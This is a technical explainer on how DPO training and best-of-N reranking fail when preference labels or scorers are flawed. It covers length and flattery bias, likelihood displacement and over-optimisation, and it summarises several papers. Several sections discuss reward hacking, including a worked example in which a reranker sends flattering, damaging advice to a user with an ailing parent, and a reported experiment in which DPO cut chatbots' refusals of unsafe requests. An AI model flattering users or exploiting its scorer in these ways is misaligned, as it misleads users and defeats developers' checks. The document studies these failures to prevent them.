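Smoothing limits the damage from a single wrong label, but it doesn't recover the true preference. In the earlier example, smoothing at ε = 0.2 treats the recorded 74% as 64%, and the fitted log-odds fall again, from 1.05 to 0.59. A developer who knew the error rate could instead reverse the calculation: (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.90. The result is sensitive to the assumed error rate. A rate of 25% would give 98%, and any rate between 26% and 50% would give an impossible share above 100%.

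Smoothing also helps when labels are too consistent, as they may be when a language model supplies them. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that near-certain preferences can make a model's other predictions unstable. Suppose 99% of judges prefer reply A to a poor reply C, and 98% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 67% should then prefer A to B. If the trained model puts the first figure at 98.01% instead, the prediction for A against B falls to 50%. If it puts it at 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5% (the paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%). Smoothing these shares with ε = 0.1 would keep all three predictions between 50% and 54%, which is more stable but hides most of A's advantage over B. Comparing A and B directly would be more informative than collecting more comparisons with an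 obviously poor reply.

### Systematic bias

Suppose 60% of careful judges would prefer a short reply about the user's own wishes to a long one that gives a verdict. The log-odds for the short reply are 0.41. If the labellers' unconscious preference for length lowers the log-odds by 1, they become −0.59, and only 36% of the labels favour the short reply. Collecting ten times as many labels would make the 36% estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Flattery or a confident tone would have the same effect if labellers rewarded it. Label smoothing wouldn't help, because it shrinks the margin DPO learns between the two replies without changing its sign.

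Length is easy to measure and easy for a model to learn. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested how well the length of a reply predicted its implicit reward on new prompts. Length explained much more of the variation in reward for a 1-billion-parameter model than for models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It also explained more when a strong KL penalty kept the model close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or is tightly constrained. If so, a high β reduces the total change in behaviour, but length may account for a larger share of that change.

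A version of DPO with a length correction achieved better length-adjusted win rates, but the model still deteriorated when it moved too far from the reference model. At small KL divergences, this version did worse than ordinary DPO.

To remove a bias, a developer needs information that the biased labels don't contain, such as comparisons between responses of equal length or labels from a second group of judges. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) tests a different approach called distillation, in which the chatbot learns to reproduce a reward model's scores instead of fitting the labels directly. A pessimistic version adds a further KL penalty. Distillation performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased data and significantly better than DPO on biased data. The reward model can still learn the labellers' bias, so a developer using distillation also needs to check the scores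 independently.

### Annotators with different values

Shirali and colleagues showed that when annotators sincerely disagree, DPO ranks replies by their Borda count, which can differ from the ranking by average score. Suppose 80% of annotators rate a brisk reply one point above a gentle one, while the other 20% find the brisk one hurtful and rate it six points below. The brisk reply scores 0.4 points lower on average, but 59% of the labels favour it, so DPO makes it more common relative to the gentle one.

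Those labels look exactly like the labels from a uniform group who all rate the brisk reply 0.34 points higher, so no method that uses only anonymous labels can distinguish the two populations. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that the ranking by average score can't be learned without some information about who gave which label.

Researchers used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to check how often the choice of comparisons might change a ranking in practice. They estimated scores for the answer options, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. This changed the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top-ranked option for 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. A developer's choice of which replies to compare could therefore affect which values a chatbot learns,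 even if the annotators stay the same.

One remedy needs only pairs of labels that the developer knows came from the same person. These labels make it possible to estimate V, the variance between annotators in the score gap. If the average gap is m, the expected share of labels is approximately

$$\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. In a small artificial task with three groups of annotators, DPO favoured a compromise that scored lower on average than the options on either side. Adding the second term moved the model towards the better options, and giving that term extra weight moved it closer still.

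A more exact remedy is to have every group label every pair and keep only the pairs on which all groups agree. The odds that all groups choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of the groups' separate odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of the groups' score gaps. Dividing that sum by the number of groups gives the average gap. The drawback is that the developer discards every disagreement, and Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any direct loss of this kind that reliably finds the best average solution must do so.

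In a test of the second remedy on Llama 3 8B, with three simulated groups who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the agreement of DPO's implicit reward with the true average score rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. A conventional reward model improved by the same amount, from 89.6% to 93.9%. Switching from DPO to a separate reward model made a much larger difference than the remedy did. The test also understates the cost of labelling, because the software kept drawing simulated labels for each pair until the groups agreed.

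Shirali and colleagues therefore suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores and using them to relabel the pairs before DPO. This uses all the data, but the developer must be able to identify the groups and pay for several reward models. Shirali and colleagues consider the average a natural default but accept that a developer might give disadvantaged people more weight. For a chosen value such as honesty, the developer may not want an average of annotators' preferences to decide which response is better.

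### Replies that the pairs leave out

DPO's loss depends only on the replies in the preference pairs. Suppose the developer of the caring chatbot collects many comparisons between helping and giving a verdict, but none that involve hedging. At β = 1, the loss is lowest whenever helping is 1.23 times as common as a verdict. The loss is therefore equally low for the ideal solution, with 34% helping, 38% hedging and 28% verdicts, and for a chatbot that hedges 99% of the time, helps 0.55% of the time and gives a verdict 0.45% of the time.

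Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that, once the loss is at its minimum, it stays there if one multiplies the probabilities of all the replies in the data by the same factor and distributes the remaining probability among other replies in any way. This lack of constraint matters most for off-policy pairs, whose replies come from people or another model, because those replies may not include what the chatbot itself would write.

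In practice, the outcome depends on where training starts and how the network links one reply to another. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step, first to imitate one sequence of actions and then to prefer that sequence to another. DPO and two related methods all made both sequences less probable and moved substantial probability to other sequences.

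Kim, Bai and colleagues recommend online DPO, a form of the on-policy training described earlier. If a reply became more likely in one round without anyone noticing, it can appear in the next round's pairs and be rejected. But fresh replies don't solve every problem, because two replies from the same chatbot are often very similar.

### Likelihood displacement

In likelihood displacement, DPO makes the chosen replies less probable. Suppose a chatbot can help, give a verdict or hedge, and DPO lowers the probability of helping from 0.10 to 0.05 and that of a verdict from 0.60 to 0.01. Helping goes from one sixth as likely as a verdict to five times as likely. At β = 1, the loss on a pair in which helping is the chosen reply therefore falls from 0.69 to 0.03, but the chatbot helps half as often as before and hedges 94% of the time.

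*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected reply's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen reply's probability. The margin between the two replies depends on the logarithms of their probabilities, so halving a rejected reply's probability from 0.01 to 0.005 widens it as much as doubling a chosen reply's probability from 0.5 to 1. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a run in which the chosen reply's probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected reply's probability fell throughout. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that a 410-million-parameter Pythia model shifted probability towards outputs that were already likely, and that improbable replies lost a disproportionate share.

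The freed probability can even go to replies with the opposite meaning. A language model represents its context as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and has another vector for each possible next token. A token is more probable when its vector matches the context vector more closely. If DPO trains the model to favour "No" over "Never", it moves the context vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Both words express refusal, so the subtraction cancels much of their shared meaning.

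In an invented example with one coordinate for agreement and one for plainness, "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). Moving the context by this amount adds 2 to the score of "Yes", 0 to that of "No" and −2 to that of "Never". The loss falls because the score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", but the score of "Yes" rises most. If these are the only possible tokens, then once "Yes" is more probable than "Never", every further step in this direction makes "No" less probable.

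Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) developed this explanation in *Unintentional Unalignment* and tested it on models that are now outdated. They first trained each model to give the preferred one-word answer to statements, then ran DPO on a single statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case. Displacement therefore doesn't require large datasets or long replies, and it isn't always harmful.

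Razin and colleagues tried to make two chatbots refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two replies to each request from the chatbot itself and marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so they used a reward model to rank them. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusal rates on held-out test requests fell by similar amounts. The preference data were on-policy and consistently ranked refusal above compliance, but most pairs compared two refusals.

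A developer can look for such pairs before training. Razin and colleagues add up the model's context vectors over all the tokens of the chosen reply to get H⁺, do the same for the rejected reply to get H⁻, and compute

$$\langle H^{+},H^{-}\rangle-\lVert H^{+}\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the replies have similar internal representations. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The probability of the chosen replies fell more with the higher-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict these falls.

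### Remedies for displacement

In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more brought the drop back. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen replies also prevented the drop, though filtering increased refusals more. The problem also did not occur when Razin and colleagues trained the chatbots on more varied replies that came from other models and were labelled by people. A developer who draws both replies from one chatbot should therefore check how many pairs differ on the chosen value.

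A more recent approach changes the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* shows that DPO's loss also corresponds to a second optimisation problem, in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only the replies in the data. If some reply outside the data scores at least as well as those in it, the best solution to this second problem cuts the probability of every reply in the data to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original value. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is smallest when a reply keeps its original probability. In effect, it multiplies β by π_ref/π_θ for each reply. If a chosen reply becomes half as probable, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model.

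In tests with Llama 3 8B Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 compared the trained models with the original. χPO, an earlier method designed to limit over-optimisation, served as another comparison:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the original model. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen replies that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Chosen replies still lost probability under SquaredPO, but by less. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead on two general chat benchmarks, so stopping early worked about as well as changing the loss. The win rates come from one model and one dataset, with settings that suited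 DPO.

A fall in the chosen replies' probability isn't always a fault. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues explain that developers often train the reference model to imitate the chosen replies before DPO. The average log-ratio of those replies is then approximately −KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which must fall below zero as the model moves away from the reference model. In their experiments, win rates first rose and then fell as the chosen replies lost probability. A developer therefore needs to check both the probabilities of the chosen replies and what the chatbot writes in their place.

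### Over-optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model for the chatbot to exploit, but it can still fit the preference pairs more closely while real quality falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured this in 2024 by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses, which depend on the margin m as follows:

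| Method | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Always rewards a wider margin |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Aims for a margin of 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Stops once the margin reaches 1 |

GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. With a weak KL penalty, most models performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest and deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

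With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the win rates approximately followed

$$W(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula has the same shape as an earlier one for over-optimisation of separate scorers, and its peak is at log d = a/b − 1. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a peak more strongly than this particular formula.

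Neither DPO's loss nor the accuracy of its implicit reward correlated much with the win rate. A developer who saves the version with the lowest loss may therefore release a worse chatbot than one from earlier in the same run. It is safer to sample replies throughout training and have them compared by judges who did not supply the training labels.

The SquaredPO results show the same decline in a larger model that had already been instruction-tuned. Another response is to vary β between pairs, as in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. During training, the software estimates how a slightly higher or lower β would affect the separation between the two replies, then adjusts β to separate them better. This needs no extra passes through the models because it reuses probabilities that DPO already computes. The method outperformed most other direct methods on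 general chat benchmarks. But better separation helps only if the label is right, because a wrong label trains the model to favour the worse reply.

### The implicit reward on new prompts

A DPO model cannot rank unfamiliar replies better than its implicit reward does. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models trained on the same preferences. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, all now outdated, on three datasets of chat preferences.

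The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments on new examples from the same dataset, and in over 90% of those on examples from other datasets. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The explicit model also did better when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the source of the replies.

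In the later experiments by Razin and colleagues, the implicit reward usually did worse than a conventional reward model when replies were reworded, but not when the topic changed to mathematics or code. A developer should therefore test whether the implicit reward still gives higher scores to replies that express a chosen value when the wording changes, not only when the topic does.

The difference in accuracy can matter more when a developer uses the reward to label new pairs. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO and then ran two further rounds on fresh replies. After the first training, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1%. The further rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the DPO model's own implicit reward.

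## How reranking fails when the scorer is flawed

Suppose 1% of the reference model's replies to the user with the ailing parent are flattering ("You're so devoted, of course you should quit"), and the scorer wrongly ranks these above all others. The user then gets a flattering reply whenever the N candidates include at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. With the same chatbot and scorer, that probability is 15% for best-of-16 and 72% for best-of-128.

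The table shows what happens when the scorer gives a flattering verdict 3 points, although every verdict is really worth 0. All the scorer's other scores are correct. The win rate is what a strict judge with access to the true scores would report.

| N | Flatters | Helps | Scorer's average | True average | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 74% |
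| 16 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 1.55 | 82% |
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 2.47 | 1.05 | 64% |
| 128 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 2.72 | 0.55 | 48% |
| 256 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 35% |

The scorer's average keeps rising as N grows, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady improvement. But the true average peaks at N = 17, and by N = 256 users would be better off without a reranker. Researchers call this inference-time reward hacking, which is over-optimisation caused by selection alone rather than training.

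### Why a larger N finds the scorer's errors

Reranking with a small N provides most of the benefit before rare errors become common. Helpful replies make up 10% of the reference model's output, so 30 draws include at least one 96% of the time, and further draws add very little. Flattering replies make up only 1%, so their share of what users receive keeps growing well beyond 30 draws.

The scorer in this example would pass an ordinary accuracy test. It misranks only 1.4% of random pairs of replies, counting half a mistake when it ranks one of two equally good replies above the other. But best-of-N selects mainly from the top of the ranking, where all the mistakes are. At N = 64, nearly half of the selected replies come from the top 1%.

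Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?* (a different team from the inventors of BoNBoN), turn this into an exact account. Let Q(u) be the average true score of replies at rank u in the scorer's ordering, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The average true score under best-of-N is then

$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

They prove that V can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, and that V never has more peaks and troughs than Q. Adding one more candidate changes V mainly through replies near rank 1 − 1/N. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of replies therefore stays almost invisible until N approaches 1,000, so a test with 100 candidates can't rule it out.

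Selection also makes the winner look better than it is, even when it does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Suppose that true scores and the scorer's errors are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The winner of 16 draws then has an average score of about 2.50, half of which is error. Its true score averages about 1.25, which is still much better than the reference model's average of 0 and continues to rise with N.

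Whether the true average eventually falls depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues consider true scores within a fixed range and errors that don't depend on them. Best-of-N keeps improving if the errors are normal, but reaches a plateau if they follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme errors more often. If the errors have still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, and the winner ends up no better than a random reply. Even normal errors can make the outcome worse than random if they are largest on bad replies. In one simulation of this kind, V fell at large N although the scorer ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

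### True quality as a function of divergence

The classic measurements are those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the judges. It labelled pairs of replies, the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels, and they then optimised a chatbot against a small model while tracking its gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gain in gold score approximately followed

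$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α is the initial slope for best-of-N, and β (not DPO's setting) determines how quickly the scorer's errors outweigh its benefits. Each method has its own fitted values. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. Best-of-16 reaches only d = 1.35 and best-of-64 only 1.78, so quadrupling N moves the reranker a short way along the curve. The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently, but reinforcement learning also needed a much larger divergence to reach the same score, so equal values of d don't represent equal amounts of optimisation.

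The language models in the 2022 study are long outdated. The shape of its curves has held up better than the constants, and its formula for reinforcement learning later also fitted over-optimisation in DPO. The study did not settle how the curves depend on the number of comparisons used to train the scorer.

### How many comparisons a given amount of optimisation needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply an answer. In their model, the true scores of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons, and any given reply suits a given message with probability p. If K is the permitted KL divergence, no method can raise the average true score by more than

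$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term in the minimum comes from counting replies. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the message. The comparisons contain no information about any other reply, so the developer has to treat the rest as average. The best of 2pM normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2pM) above the mean. Allowing more divergence than log(pM) therefore brings no gain in this model and risks over-optimisation.

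Collecting more data increases the room for optimisation only slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.69 nats to the useful divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million, with p = 1, raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

The analysis describes growth well but estimates N poorly. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable scorer can achieve gains of the same form, with log(p√(2M)) instead of log(1 + 2pM). They describe the two bounds as close because the gains differ by a factor of only about √2 when M is large. But N depends exponentially on the divergence, so the two bounds can imply very different values of N. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limits on the divergence are 2.0 and 8.7 nats, which correspond to best-of-20 and best-of-16,000.

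Their experiments support the predicted growth. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts, then trained scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. For both best-of-N and the tilted distribution, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains and fitted better than a straight line or a curve in √M. Noise in the labels didn't change the pattern. However, both the model and the experiments assume that labels come from the true scores, apart from random noise, so the results don't cover a bias shared across the labels. As with DPO, more comparisons wouldn't remove such a bias.

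### The dispute over best-of-N

With an imperfect scorer, whether a cleverer selection rule would do better than best-of-N depends on how success is measured. Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that best-of-N can fall short on the average true score, while Sriraman and Block showed that it is nearly optimal for win rate. The two teams also judge the scorer differently.

Huang and colleagues measure the scorer's quality by ε², its squared error averaged over ordinary replies from the reference model. Best-of-N can make a reply at most N times as likely as before, so errors that are rare in ordinary replies can become up to N times as common. The resulting loss is at most of the order of √(Nε²), while the loss from not finding good replies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The best compromise is an N of the order of ε^(−2/3), which leaves a loss of the order of ε^(2/3), whereas the best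 possible method loses only about ε. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which no choice of N reduces the loss below the order of ε^(2/3). With ε = 0.001, and ignoring constants and coverage, best-of-N would draw 100 replies and lose 0.01 points, ten times the minimum.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, weights each candidate in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold and gives no weight to candidates below it. The software then accepts or rejects candidates at random according to these weights. A linear weight grows much more slowly at high scores than soft best-of-N's exponential weight, so a few extreme scores can't dominate. A setting separate from N controls the strength of selection, so drawing more candidates makes the method more exact without making selection stronger. The method's guarantee holds however large N becomes.

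They tested it on benchmarks with checkable answers, using models from 2024 and earlier. With 8,192 draws from Phi-3-Mini and a weak scorer of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest scorer, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because they tuned its strength but left N at 8,192.

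Sriraman and Block object to both squared error and the average true score as measures. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared error but not which replies the reranker sends. And where the only evidence is comparisons, it's unclear in what sense a true numerical score exists. They instead measure the scorer by the share of random pairs it orders wrongly, and the replies by their win rate. The scorer's errors then lower the win rate by an amount on the order of N times that share, up to a logarithmic factor. The constructions that defeat best-of-N in the earlier paper no longer work, because they depend on a few rare replies with very different true scores. Such replies can change an average a lot, but they barely affect a win rate because each can only win or lose a comparison.

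Win rate ignores how bad the worst replies are, which often matters when giving a chatbot chosen values. If the flattering reply in the example instead does real damage, perhaps by encouraging an exhausted user to give up a livelihood, and is worth −50, best-of-16 still beats the reference model in 78% of comparisons. But its average true score is −5.9, compared with 0 for the reference model, because 15% of its replies are damaging, compared with 1% of the reference model's. Where the developer wants to prevent serious harm, the average score or the rate of serious failures is a better guide than win rate.

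The dispute disappears if the value is a pass-or-fail rule. If a share p of the reranked replies pass and a share q of the reference model's replies pass, the win rate is ½ + (p − q)/2, so the pass rate and the win rate rise together. Both papers find that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in this case. However, such a rule treats a small lapse and a disastrous one alike.

Neither analysis makes a large N safe. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing N replies and sending a random one from the best N/M, so that M alone sets the strength of selection. In the original flattery example, with M = 16 and a very large N, the software chooses from the top 6.25% of replies. Of these, 16% flatter and 84% help, so the average true score is 1.68. This is higher than best-of-N achieves at any N, and drawing more replies doesn't lower it. With M = 100, however, every selected reply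 would flatter. The method doesn't need true scores, but the right M depends on how common the scorer's errors are, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

### Calibrating N or the temperature

If the developer can obtain true scores for a sample of replies, the formula for V gives the best N directly. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, ranks the sampled replies by the scorer, attaches their true scores and finds the N at which a further increase would neither help nor hurt:

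$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

In the flattery example, the solution is about 16.5. For soft best-of-N, the software keeps N fixed and looks for the temperature at which higher-ranked replies, among those it would send, no longer tend to have higher true scores. If the scorer is wrong throughout, the best setting effectively switches the reranker off.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 replies to one prompt, using a scorer that was correct except in its top few per cent, where they made higher scores correspond to lower quality. When the top 5% was faulty, soft best-of-N with the tuned temperature had a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 draws onwards. They then trained small scorers on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 replies each. Where the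 true score rose and then fell, the tuned methods stopped at or near the peak. The Pythia models they used were small and already old, but the calculation doesn't depend on them.

HedgeTune searches for a single peak, which is risky because the true average can have more than one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true score, but this claim is too general. Suppose that replies between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the scorer's ranking are worth 1, those in the top 0.1% are also worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The true average under best-of-N rises to 0.50 at N = 9, falls to 0.09 near N = 80, then rises to 0.63 at N = 1,000. It is safer to use the result from Gui and colleagues, which ties the number of turning points to the shape of Q. A developer with a labelled sample should plot V over the whole range of N instead of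 relying on one solution of the equation.

The true scores can come from people, or from a judge that is too slow or expensive to run on every message. The developer needs them only once for each combination of chatbot and scorer. But the sample must be large enough to contain the errors. A sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of including none of the flattering ones.

### Testing the top of the ranking

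Gui and colleagues use labelled replies for a narrower purpose, to find out whether a reranker is at risk. Their measure, tail excess, is the average true score of the top-ranked replies minus the average of all replies. A negative value means that the top-ranked replies are worse, on average, than randomly chosen ones. They use half of the data to measure the tail excess and choose a limit on N, then check on the other half whether the limit helps.

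The test was applied to 13 reward models on five public benchmarks with checkable answers, with 32 replies per prompt. Only six of the 65 combinations of model and benchmark had a negative tail excess, all of them on a programming benchmark. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on that benchmark peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, any reranking lowered accuracy, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at N = 32. Across the six combinations, limiting N gave accuracy 9.2 points higher on average than best-of-32, and soft best-of-N did almost exactly as well as limiting N.

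These results are reassuring about moderate values of N, at least for tasks with right answers. They give little reason to prefer tail excess to a scorer's ordinary accuracy on pairs, which predicted where a limit would help almost as well (0.972 against 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Tail excess has the advantage of showing which values of N are dangerous, but it can miss problems in a group too small for the sample to resolve. With 32 replies per prompt, the test uses the top four, or 12.5%. In the flattery example, that group is 1.2 points better than average, so the reranker would pass even though the top 1% is 0.5 points worse than average.

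In a separate experiment, the Tulu 3 reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model was given the question and answer in the usual layout, accuracy showed no clear decline as the number of answers grew. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked with 4 answers to choose from and was 6 points lower with 256. The missing question does not fully explain the drop, because replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual layout caused no clear decline. Gui and colleagues suspect that the changed chat format was partly responsible. A scorer that works well in one piece of software may therefore fail in another that lays out the conversation differently.

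### Penalising unfamiliar replies

Labelled samples are hard to get for many chosen values. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do without them. They lower the scores of atypical replies because a scorer is most reliable on typical ones.

To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the internal representation that the scorer forms of each reply. The training replies are ordinary ones from the chatbot, without any labels. The predictor becomes accurate on replies like these and stays inaccurate on unusual ones, so its error can serve as a penalty. If T(x, y) is the scorer's internal representation of a reply and P(x, y) the prediction, the reranker sends the candidate with the highest value of

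$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

They call the penalty caution, because a similar prediction error serves as a reward for curiosity in reinforcement learning. Their tests used Llama 3.2 3B and the same weak 1.4-billion-parameter scorer that had failed in the tests of inference-time pessimism. They trained the predictor only on replies to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

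| Benchmark | Scorer alone | Scorer with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline on all three benchmarks. On the two that were new to the predictor, ignoring the scorer and sending the most familiar reply worked best, so the scorer was a very poor guide there, and it is unclear what familiarity was measuring. In an example that Yu and colleagues examine, the scorer gave the highest score to a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format. With caution added, the top-ranked reply was a short, correct one that followed the format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing replies in the expected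 format.

Larger predictors reproduced the scorer's representations more accurately but did worse at reranking, because they were also accurate on unusual replies. Predicting a random network's output instead of the scorer's representations helped much less.

Caution requires access to the scorer's internals. The developer also needs some evidence of true quality to choose λ, though settings from 0.6 to 0.8 worked about equally well on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety and alignment, but their experiments cover only reasoning. Caution may also penalise the conduct the developer wants, because developers usually introduce a reranker when that conduct is uncommon. If only one in a thousand of the reference model's replies helps the user decide, a helpful reply is unfamiliar too, and the penalty may remove it along with the flattery.

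### Adapting to the distribution of scores

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use still less information, only the scores of the candidates for the current message, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They argue for strongly favouring the top scores when high scores are rare, because a more cautious rule would waste the few outstanding candidates. When many candidates score near the maximum, they recommend favouring the top scores less strongly, because there is little left to gain and the scorer's errors may decide the order.

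The software estimates the crowding, κ, from the gaps between the top scores and the maximum, using a standard statistical tool called the Hill estimator. It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant that the developer chooses, and picks a candidate at random with weights proportional to

$$\Big[1+(\alpha-1)\,\frac{r}{\lambda}\Big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

As α approaches 1, the weighting becomes exponential, as in soft best-of-N. At α = 2 it is linear, as in inference-time pessimism. With λ = 0.1 and exponential weighting, a candidate that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5. That ratio falls to 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

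Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and the everyday instructions of AlpacaFarm, where a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true score. On AlpacaFarm, the true score eventually fell under ordinary and soft best-of-N as the number of candidates grew, and it stopped improving early under pessimism. Best-of-Tails kept it high at large N. The crowding varied widely between prompts, which supports their case against using one fixed rule for every message. They caution that their estimate of crowding is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, a range that includes most rerankers practical for a live chatbot, and that it can be wrong when scores form several clusters.

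A developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the top candidates are really the best replies. If the flattering replies in the example were in fact the best, the scores and the rule's choice would be the same, but the developer would want the opposite strategy. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores, taken alone, was a poor predictor of where limiting N would help, at 0.355 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. They didn't test Best-of-Tails because their data lacked the fixed maximum score it requires. Their result still suggests that a developer should check any rule based only on scores against a sample of independently judged replies.

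## Experiments that compare the two methods directly

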